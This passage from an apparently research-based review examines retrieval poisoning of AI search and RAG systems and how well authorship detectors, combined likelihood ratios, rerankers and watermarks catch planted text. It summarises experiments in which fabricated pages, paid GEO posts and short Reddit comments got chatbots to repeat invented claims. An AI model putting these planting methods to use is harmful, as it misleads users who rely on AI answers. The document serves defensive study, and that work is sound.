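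One set of articles described the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented technique that supposedly prevents bubbles from forming in spacecraft fuel tanks. Another promoted an invented keyboard. A third used made-up statistics to argue about a real question, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The researchers put nine articles on each topic online, one per site, and questioned all ten services every day for a week. The table's percentages include only responses from the day a service first cited one of the articles.

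| Topic | Services that cited an article | Responses citing one | Responses repeating an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| AI and junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

Over the week and across all three topics, the services cited a planted article in 17.5% of responses and repeated an invented detail in 7.5%. DeepSeek never cited a planted article. Qwen cited none on the invented concept but did cite some on the other two topics. The articles probably did worst on the programmer question because many people had already written about it, although the topics also differ in other ways.

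Liu and colleagues then repeated the test with ten more invented subjects, including a late-night soy milk stall and a theme park, using three posts for each. The test worked for nine of them, and between three and eight services cited each one. It failed for an aroma storage box, apparently because the services misread its name and so never searched for the right pages.

In all five matched tests, the article on a frequently cited site appeared in answers first. The best result for a rarely cited site took 20 posts, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress blog got no citation within a week. It is unclear why that blog failed when Germain's little-visited personal site succeeded within a day, but site age and search engines' indexing speed may be part of the reason.

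Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, studied data voids, which are subjects on which the web has little or no reliable content. They invented 56 claims, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were all painted red, and published one page about each. They then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted page appeared in 31% of responses, nearly always as a cited source. The figure was 42.3% without the 15 pages on new sites that the researchers had not submitted to a search engine, which implies that those pages almost never appeared. Sceptical questions helped only slightly, and the models attached a warning to 26.8% of the planted content they used.

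Language models wrote most of the planted text in both studies. Liu and colleagues drafted their articles with ChatGPT and edited them by hand. Guerra and colleagues had ChatGPT-5.2 write pages of 700 to 1,000 words, partly to keep their style consistent. Neither team ran a detector on its pages. A good commercial detector would probably have flagged many of the Guerra pages, since they were long and at most ten were heavily edited by hand. The Liu articles are harder to judge because many appeared on Chinese sites, whereas most published tests of detectors use English, and the researchers don't report how heavily they edited them.

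Liu and colleagues also paid a company $14 to plant their story about a fictitious medical imaging technique. The company sells visibility in AI answers, a service known as generative engine optimisation. Within 28 minutes, it had delivered 13 posts on five Chinese sites. An hour later, Doubao cited one of them and repeated the fictitious details. The company had said that it rewrites clients' material for each site. The speed suggests that it used software to do this, but the researchers did not establish its method.

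A defender who finds planted text also has to remove it from the system. Liu and colleagues deleted all their articles after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing the invented concept four days later. It was probably using stored copies of the pages, so a service that screens only new pages would keep using any planted text it had already stored.

### Short comments in Reddit threads

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech studied AI systems that answer a question by running many searches and writing a report with citations. They noticed that these systems often return to the same few Reddit threads and other user-written pages, even when users phrase the question differently. An attacker can therefore influence many answers by adding a comment to one of those threads, without creating a whole page.

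The researchers tested this without posting anything. Their software intercepted the search results of three open systems and added a sentence of about 13 words, written by GPT-4o-mini, to the text returned from one frequently retrieved page. One such sentence recommended Sol Azteca, a nonexistent Mexican restaurant near Austin. In a second test, they added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, on up to three pages per topic.

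| System | Runs that retrieved the short sentence | Reports naming the fake product or service | The same, with full threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 18.8% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 18.3% |

The paper's headline figure, 38% to 51%, is higher because it counts only the runs in which the system retrieved the planted sentence.

The attack worked much better on some of the 11 topics than on others. When a system retrieved the planted sentence, it named a fake roadside assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports, but a fake cryptocurrency in at most 30%. The attack failed for weight-loss supplements because no system retrieved the altered page. For muscle-building supplements, only OmniThink retrieved it, and its reports never mentioned the fake product. In a later test with 460 questions about less established supplements, a made-up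 compound appeared in 10% of the reports.

These results come from research systems running a small, fairly old model. Zhang and colleagues could not run the attack on commercial products without polluting the real web, so they only counted the products' citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research but 0.4% in OpenAI's equivalent, which suggests that an attacker would have far fewer opportunities in OpenAI's product.

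This study is unusual because it tested an authorship detector on planted text. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 search snippets containing a planted sentence with 300 ordinary ones of the same length. Binoculars, running on two GPT-2 models, had an AUROC of 65%. Its scores averaged 1.14 for the planted snippets (standard deviation 0.05) and 1.17 for the ordinary ones (standard deviation 0.06). If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary snippets would catch only 8% or 9% of the planted ones. That is about 1.7 times the rate for ordinary snippets, so a flag would be close to useless.

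The test was difficult for the detector. Each planted snippet also contained the original search result, so someone else had written much of its text, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. But Pangram would have rejected a 13-word comment as too short. A defender could ask for more text by the same user, but this helps only if the attacker reuses one account.

According to Zhang and colleagues, moderators of supplement forums on Reddit have acknowledged that people are already trying to influence AI answers this way. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that one forum, r/biohackers, banned discussion of peptides. Neither source establishes whether people or models wrote the comments.

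A personal tone does not help in deciding whether a person wrote a text. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses an experiment in which researchers secretly ran 34 model-driven accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum. Over four months, the accounts posted more than 1,500 comments adapted to each reader's apparent age, gender and politics. The wider community learned of the experiment only when the moderators announced it in April 2025. The comments aimed to persuade people, but an attacker could use the same method to plant personal recommendations for a search system to find.

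### Large networks of sites and reports

Text produced in bulk looks like a better target for a detector. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026), Anika Collier Navaroli describes a fake American think tank that appears to have existed to give chatbots pro-Israel arguments. Its website published a hundred reports in nine days, 73 of them within two days. The reports totaled more than half a million words and had no named authors. The researcher Nick Cleveland-Stout traced the site to an advertising firm that received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts.

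The column doesn't say how the firm produced the reports. At 2,000 words a day, one person would need more than eight months to write half a million words, so a model probably wrote much of the text, unless a team had prepared the reports in advance. The reports average over 5,000 words each, which would give a detector plenty of evidence. The column doesn't show that any chatbot repeated them.

A large volume of false content doesn't by itself prove that a model was involved. Zhang and colleagues mention an editor of Chinese Wikipedia who invented hundreds of articles about Russian history. The hoax went unnoticed for more than a decade and came to light in 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

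The best-known network of this kind is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin news in many languages. Its operators mostly copy material from Russian state media and Telegram channels and translate it automatically, rather than having a model write each article. If a person wrote the original, a copied article is human-written, and a perfect authorship detector would not flag it. A translated article is a borderline case, and a detector trained mainly on chatbot prose may or may not flag it. Comparing the articles with their Russian sources would probably identify more of the network than a detector would.

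Researchers disagree about why such sites turn up in chatbots' answers. One explanation is that the network publishes so many articles that AI systems can hardly avoid them. Guerra and colleagues cite a study by Alyukov and colleagues that instead attributes the appearance of Kremlin-linked sites to data voids, which are topics that reliable outlets haven't covered. On this view, a chatbot cites such a site when a user asks about one of these topics, and the number of copies matters much less.

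The experiments on live search fit the second explanation somewhat better. In the study by Guerra and colleagues, one page was often enough to fill a void. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 20 posts on Sohu produced only about five times as many citations as one post. This comparison is rough because each number of posts was for a different invented product. Neither study tested a network with millions of articles, and neither rules out that such a network could create an impression of wide agreement.

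The dispute affects how much a defender should expect from a detector. If one well-placed page produces most of the effect, an attacker has less need to generate text with a model and can write the page by hand.

### Who writes real planted text

The table compares the cases. In one, which Germain described to Scientific American, AI answers about a medical product drew on a fake study that a company had posted online.

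| Planted text | Who or what wrote it | Where it surfaced | Could a detector have flagged it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot dog ranking | A journalist | Google, ChatGPT | Only by mistake |
| Invented concept | ChatGPT, with human editing | 8 of 10 services | Possibly |
| 56 pages on invented claims | ChatGPT-5.2 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Sonar Pro | Probably |
| Posts bought for $14 | Unknown | Doubao | Unknown |
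| Rabies story | Unknown | DuckDuckGo | Doubtful, as the quoted post is short |
| Company's fake medical study | Unknown | AI search answers | Unknown |
| Supplement promotion on Reddit | Unknown | No specific answer reported | Doubtful if the comments were short |
| Fake think tank's reports | Unknown, probably a model | No specific answer reported | Probably, if a model wrote them |

Authorship is known only for the text planted by a journalist and two research teams, who later explained how they did it. It is unknown in all of the last four rows, where nobody was running a test. These cases show that both human-written and model-written pages can mislead AI search, but they provide almost no evidence about which kind attackers use more.

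The known cases are compatible with people having written all of the text that real attackers plant, and also with models having written all of it. In the running example, the likelihood ratio would be 4.8 if models wrote it all, but about 0.05 if people did, which would make a flag strong evidence that a passage is legitimate.

Knowing whether people or models wrote the text in those four cases would not help much in estimating how much planted text is machine-written. If the four were a random sample, all of them would be machine-written about one time in 20 even if models wrote only 47% of planted text. They are not a random sample, because reporters noticed the rabies story for its absurdity and the think tank for publishing so much so quickly. A single plausible paragraph about an obscure product would probably attract no attention, whoever wrote it.

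A better estimate would need a sample of planted text that doesn't depend on someone having noticed it. The $14 purchase suggests one way to collect such a sample. Liu and colleagues found 13 companies that advertise services for gaining visibility in AI answers, and most of them offer to write or rewrite content. Researchers could order harmless posts from many such companies and run several detectors on them. The result would cover only commercial planting, and detector errors would make it less accurate, but it would be the first measurement of the share of planted text that is machine-written, which this whole approach depends on.

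## Using the detector's score alongside other evidence

Even if the likelihood ratio of 4.3 in the running example is about right, one flag rarely justifies removing a passage. But a defender can combine it with other evidence, such as whether reliable sources contradict the passage or whether the account that posted it also promotes a dozen unrelated companies.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

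When two signals are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. The signals are independent here if a planted passage with one flag is no more likely than other planted passages to get the other flag, and the same is true among legitimate passages.

Suppose the defender adds a contradiction check, which flags passages that disagree with other sources. In this invented example, it flags 60% of planted passages and 6% of legitimate ones, a ratio of 10. A passage flagged by both the detector and the contradiction check has a combined ratio of 4.3 × 10, or 43.

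| Evidence about a passage | Likelihood ratio | Chance it was planted, if 10 in 10,000 are | Chance it was planted, if 1 in 5 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship flag, no other check | 4.3 | 0.43% | 52% |
| Contradiction flag, no other check | 10 | 0.99% | 71% |
| Both flags | 43 | 4.1% | 92% |
| Contradiction flag but no authorship flag | 2.3 | 0.23% | 37% |

When a question is already known to be under attack, two mediocre signals together give fairly strong evidence that a passage was planted, but only 49% of planted passages get both flags.

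The last row shows that a missing authorship flag is also evidence. Its ratio is (1 − 0.811)/(1 − 0.188), or 0.23, so it makes a contradicted passage look less suspicious. This would help Thomas Germain's hot dog ranking escape detection, because a person wrote it. Adding an authorship score therefore makes machine-written attacks easier to find but human-written ones harder to find.

### When the signals overlap

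Real signals are seldom independent. The clearest case is a second authorship detector. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes on different texts. Multiplying the ratios would give 4.3 × 4.3, or about 19. But both detectors correctly flag harmless machine-written passages, so the right calculation is

P(both flags | planted) = 0.9 × 0.9² + 0.1 × 0.01² = 72.9%

P(both flags | legitimate) = 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.01² = 16.2%

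and the ratio is 4.5. The second detector adds almost nothing.

A contradiction check has less in common with an authorship detector, but the two could still flag some of the same legitimate passages. Suppose harmless machine-written pages contain more mistakes than human ones. The check might then flag 15% of the legitimate passages that the detector has flagged and 4% of the others, which is still 6% overall. For a passage that already has an authorship flag, the contradiction flag would multiply the odds that it was planted by only 60/15, or 4. The combined ratio falls from 43 to 17, and the chance that a passage with both flags was planted falls from 4.1% to 1.7% in the whole corpus. The overlap may be smaller in practice, given the weak evidence from Dolezal and colleagues that machine-written text has not made the web less accurate.

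The contradiction check also relies on the other sources being independent of one another. *GEOHunter* (2026) maps a network of accounts that publish promotional articles to get clients into AI answers, and reports that one client's articles can come from almost 200 accounts. If such accounts supply four of the five retrieved passages, the check might count them as four sources that agree and flag the fifth, which is genuine. The paper recommends treating pages from one coordinated group as dependent evidence, for instance by merging near-identical titles and copies before the system writes its answer.

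### A five-signal agent that ignores authorship

Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, built an agent that combines five signs of poisoning:

- suspicious phrases, such as orders to override earlier instructions
- odd formatting, such as repeated text or many capitals
- contradictions between the two halves of a passage
- contradictions between passages
- a vector far from those of the other retrieved passages

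Authorship is not among them. The agent merges the five into a poisoning score P and then computes a trust index

T = 0.4 F + 0.35 C + 0.25 (1 − P)

where F measures how well the retrieved passages support the answer and C how well they agree with each other. It flags the answer if T is below 0.5.

When the weights are fixed, a strong signal can have too little effect on the index. P can lower the index by at most 0.25, so a set of passages with a P of 0.9 could still score 0.59 and pass. F may even rise when an attack succeeds, because the answer then agrees with the planted passage. The researchers therefore multiply the index by a factor that falls from 1 to 0.6 as P rises from 0.7 to 1. At a P of 0.9, the factor is 0.73, which lowers the index from 0.59 to 0.43.

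They tested the parts separately with 50 questions, asking each one first with a clean collection and then with 30% of the documents poisoned. In 15 of the 100 cases, the question's own source document was poisoned.

| Version | Poisoned cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The five signals alone | 8 of 15 | 2 |
| Full index without the extra factor | 2 of 15 | 0 |
| Full index with the extra factor | 6 of 15 | 0 |

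The full index detected two fewer poisoned cases and raised two fewer false alarms, so adding evidence did not automatically help. With so few poisoned cases, the differences are only a rough guide.

The kind of attack affected detection more than the weights did. The agent caught every injected instruction but none of the passages in which only a name or number had changed. On a second collection of 40 secure programming rules, it caught 58% of these changes, but most of its flags there were false alarms.

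An authorship score would probably not have closed this gap, because the swaps followed simple rules and left nearly all of each passage in its original wording. The score might add more against PoisonedRAG passages, where a model writes the whole false story and includes no suspicious instructions. Giri and colleagues did not test that combination.

### Discarding, demoting or checking a flagged passage

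False alarms do a lot of harm when the system deletes flagged passages. In the running example, about 65% of ordinary questions lose at least one of their five passages. The authorship filter that Chen and colleagues simulated made answers less accurate on all four question sets. Deletion makes most sense when a planted answer would do serious harm, or when many other passages contain the same information.

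A system can instead keep a flagged passage and lower its weight. A false alarm then does less harm, because the information stays available. One natural rule multiplies a passage's relevance score by the probability that the passage is legitimate. If one question in 100 is under attack and has one planted passage among the five retrieved, then one retrieved passage in 500 is planted. An authorship flag raises the probability that a passage is planted to 0.9%, so its weight falls only to 0.99. With both flags from the independent example, the weight falls to 0.92. The authorship flag alone makes a large difference only when the question is known to be under attack, in which case the weight falls to 0.48. A defender who fears planted passages much more than lost ones can choose a bigger penalty, but it will apply mostly to legitimate text.

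Missing an attack or penalising it only lightly is the serious error here, because a demoted passage can still reach the model. Nothing else would outrank it on a subject that hardly anyone has written about, such as the claims that Guerra and colleagues invented.

Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, trained a reranker to demote pages rewritten to attract citations from AI search. Each training example had three pages for the same query: an original, its rewritten version and another relevant page. The reranker learned to place both ordinary pages above the rewritten one without changing the order of those two. Together, the reranker and written guidance for the answering model cut the average success rate of seven attacks from 50% to 6%, and the system kept 94% of its use of harmless evidence. The reranker does not use authorship as an explicit feature,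 but language models typically do this kind of rewriting, and the training examples include no pages that a model had merely polished. The reranker may therefore partly be demoting machine-edited text in general.

Fact-checking the flagged passages does the least harm to legitimate text, because an accurate passage is kept even if the detector flags it by mistake. However, it makes more work for the checker, who has to examine about 233 flagged passages for each planted one in the corpus of 10,000 passages. Picking passages at random would take about 1,000, so the detector cuts the work by a factor of 4.3, the same as its likelihood ratio. The checker will also find mistakes that nobody planted, which improves the answers.

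A miss is then the more serious error, because passages without a flag skip the check. In the example, these include about two of the ten planted passages, and they would include many more if the attacker had disguised them. Checking is also slow. The agent by Giri and colleagues takes about 17 seconds per query, so they suggest running it in the background and having a person review what it flags.

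### Archives where machine-written text should be rare

A detector is most useful in a collection with no legitimate machine-written text, such as an archive of reports that a company's engineers wrote and signed. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human text, it flags 81.1% of planted passages, so it is about 81 times as likely to flag a planted passage as a legitimate one (a likelihood ratio of about 81).

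Planted passages are still rare, though. With 10 among 10,000, the detector flags about 8 planted passages and 100 legitimate ones, a precision of only 7.5%. A stricter detector helps a lot here, unlike on the web, because every false alarm is a case of the detector mistaking human writing for machine writing. If the false positive rate falls to 0.01% and the detection rate stays the same, the detector flags only one legitimate passage and precision rises to 89%.

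| Legitimate passages that are machine-written | Precision at a 1% false positive rate | Precision at a 0.01% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% | 89% |
| 1% | 4.1% | 8.2% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 0.43% | 0.45% |

The advantage disappears almost as soon as staff start writing with AI. If one report in a hundred is machine-written, which a company might not notice, the strict detector's precision falls from 89% to 8%. A rule against using AI would help only if staff followed it.

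In a signed archive, the defender can easily check a flagged report by asking the person named on it whether they wrote it. That should expose a file planted under someone else's name, but not an employee who lies.

### Looking for optimisation instead of authorship

Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Flag*, measured how detectors perform when legitimate pages are machine-written. They were looking for generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of changing pages to attract AI search. Such a page may be accurate, so it differs from a planted passage, but the comparison is unusually direct.

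For each of 400 questions, the researchers collected a web page from before October 2022, had a model polish its language, and had a model write a new article from a summary of it. They treated all three as legitimate pages. They then produced 2,000 optimised pages from the human-written and model-written ones, using eight methods, one of them done by hand. The table compares Pangram with a classifier based on the language model ModernBERT. Its percentages are calculated from the paper's group sizes and accuracy figures.

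| Detector | Optimised pages flagged | Legitimate pages flagged, human-written or polished | Legitimate pages flagged, written by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 92% | 4% | 81% |
| ModernBERT, ordinary training | 80% | 1% | 28% |
| ModernBERT, paired training | 92% | 1% | 12% |

Pangram flagged optimised pages about 22 times as often as legitimate pages of human origin, but only 1.1 times as often as legitimate pages written by a model. Its flag would be nearly useless as a sign of optimisation in a company whose staff have models write their reports. The flag would be more useful if staff only used models to polish their own text, because Pangram flagged at most 8% of the polished pages. That is far below the 64% to 80% reported for lightly edited scientific abstracts.

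The researchers' own method, paired training, gives the classifier an original page and its optimised version, and pushes the optimised version's score above the original's by a fixed margin. It also gives the classifier an original and its polished version, and pushes those two scores together, so that the classifier learns not to treat a model's editing as evidence of optimisation. The resulting detector flagged optimised pages about eight times as often as it flagged legitimate pages written by a model.

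GEO-Flag does not use authorship as a feature, and its training is designed to suppress it. This seems to have helped on its own, since a version that only removed information about authorship raised the F1 score from 0.86 to 0.90. Paired training raised it to 0.94.

The researchers then ran the detector on 10,095 pages that Google Search and Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries. It flagged 8.9% of them, including 11 of 54 Amazon pages and none of 613 Wikipedia pages. Some of these must be false alarms. If a fifth of the pages were machine-written, the error rates in the table imply the detector would flag about 3% of all pages even if none of them had been optimised.

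GEO-Flag passes the pages it flags to a citation check. Of 6,663 citations on those pages, 69% led to sources with little editorial control or to pages the system could not retrieve. Chu and colleagues did not audit unflagged pages, so it is unclear whether optimised pages cite worse sources than other pages.

### Google's rules and its research on spam

Google's spam policy for web search also applies to pages based on their purpose. It bans scaled content abuse, the mass production of pages mainly to manipulate rankings, "no matter how it's created", and lists generative AI as only one way of doing this. Spam now also includes attempts to manipulate AI answers in Google Search, and offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. As written, the policy would permit an honest article written by a model and could prohibit the hot dog ranking. *SlopShape* (2026), a study of AI-written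 commercial pages, attributes this approach to detectors being unreliable on reworded text.

Enforcing a policy against text written for a certain purpose still requires observable signs of that purpose, and an account's behaviour often provides more of them than a single text. *GEOHunter* suggests looking for accounts that serve several unrelated clients, copy each other's titles, or publish bursts of articles for one client on the same day. He and Govindan's site-level scoring has the same advantage, since a site also supplies much more evidence than one passage.

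*Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues at Google, describes a system for video platforms. One part groups accounts that probably belong to the same operator, using signals such as upload times and shared infrastructure. Another scores how likely their content is to be synthetic, using text, images and sound. The system looks for groups that score highly on both coordination and synthetic content, and sends ambiguous cases to human reviewers.

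Requiring both signs protects individuals who make videos with AI, because they don't run coordinated networks. For automatic enforcement, the content classifier had 95% precision in the two categories with published results, and caught 68% and 83% of violations. Mathur and colleagues report no test without the synthetic-content score, so its contribution is unknown. It is also unclear how widely Google has used the system. A separate abstract by Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) reports that the system removed 50,000 groups with 130,000 channels in six months, but the full paper omits those figures.

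### Watermarks and the EU's marking duty

A watermark is a more certain sign of authorship than style, at least for text from a cooperating provider. In one well-known scheme, a secret key and the preceding words divide the vocabulary into two halves at each position, "green" and "red". The model slightly favours green tokens. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can repeat the division and count the green tokens. For a text of L tokens with G green ones, the detector computes

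z = (G − L/2) / (√L / 2)

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance.

If the model chooses green tokens 65% of the time, a 200-token text has about 130 green tokens and z is 4.2. Fewer than one human text in 50,000 would have that many by chance. The 41-word Tim Cook passage has perhaps 55 tokens, about 36 of them green, so z is only 2.3, and more than 1% of human texts would reach that. Many planted passages are much shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the experts who drafted the EU's marking code set their threshold for very short texts at that length after discussing it with the main providers.

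A watermark also does not show a document's purpose. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), Claude's watermark may appear even when the model only proofread or translated human writing, and it may disappear after heavy rewriting. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) adds that a person who quotes Claude can carry the mark into a human-written document.

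The main weakness of watermarks is that an attacker can choose a model without one. Mathur and colleagues note that malicious users often turn to open models for this reason, or strip out provenance data, the signed records that some tools attach to files. PoisonedRAG worked well even with Llama-2-7B, and old copies of that model will continue to produce unmarked text. If attackers avoid watermarked models while everyone else uses them, a watermark becomes evidence that a passage is legitimate. For example, if 10% of legitimate passages and 2% of planted ones had watermarks, the likelihood ratio would be 0.2.

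Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), systems new to the market from 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, while older ones had until 2 December. That grace period has ended. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

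The EU AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated content exempts tools that only assist with editing and don't substantially change the input, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). According to the same report, common technical standards for marking, and rules for making detection work across providers, are still in preparation. Until they exist, a defender may have to check a passage with each provider's own detector.

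Provenance marks may be more useful on genuine documents. A company's document system could digitally sign each report when an employee files it, and its retrieval system could treat unsigned files as suspect. A planted file would then stand out whether a person or a model wrote it, unless the attacker could also file reports as an employee.
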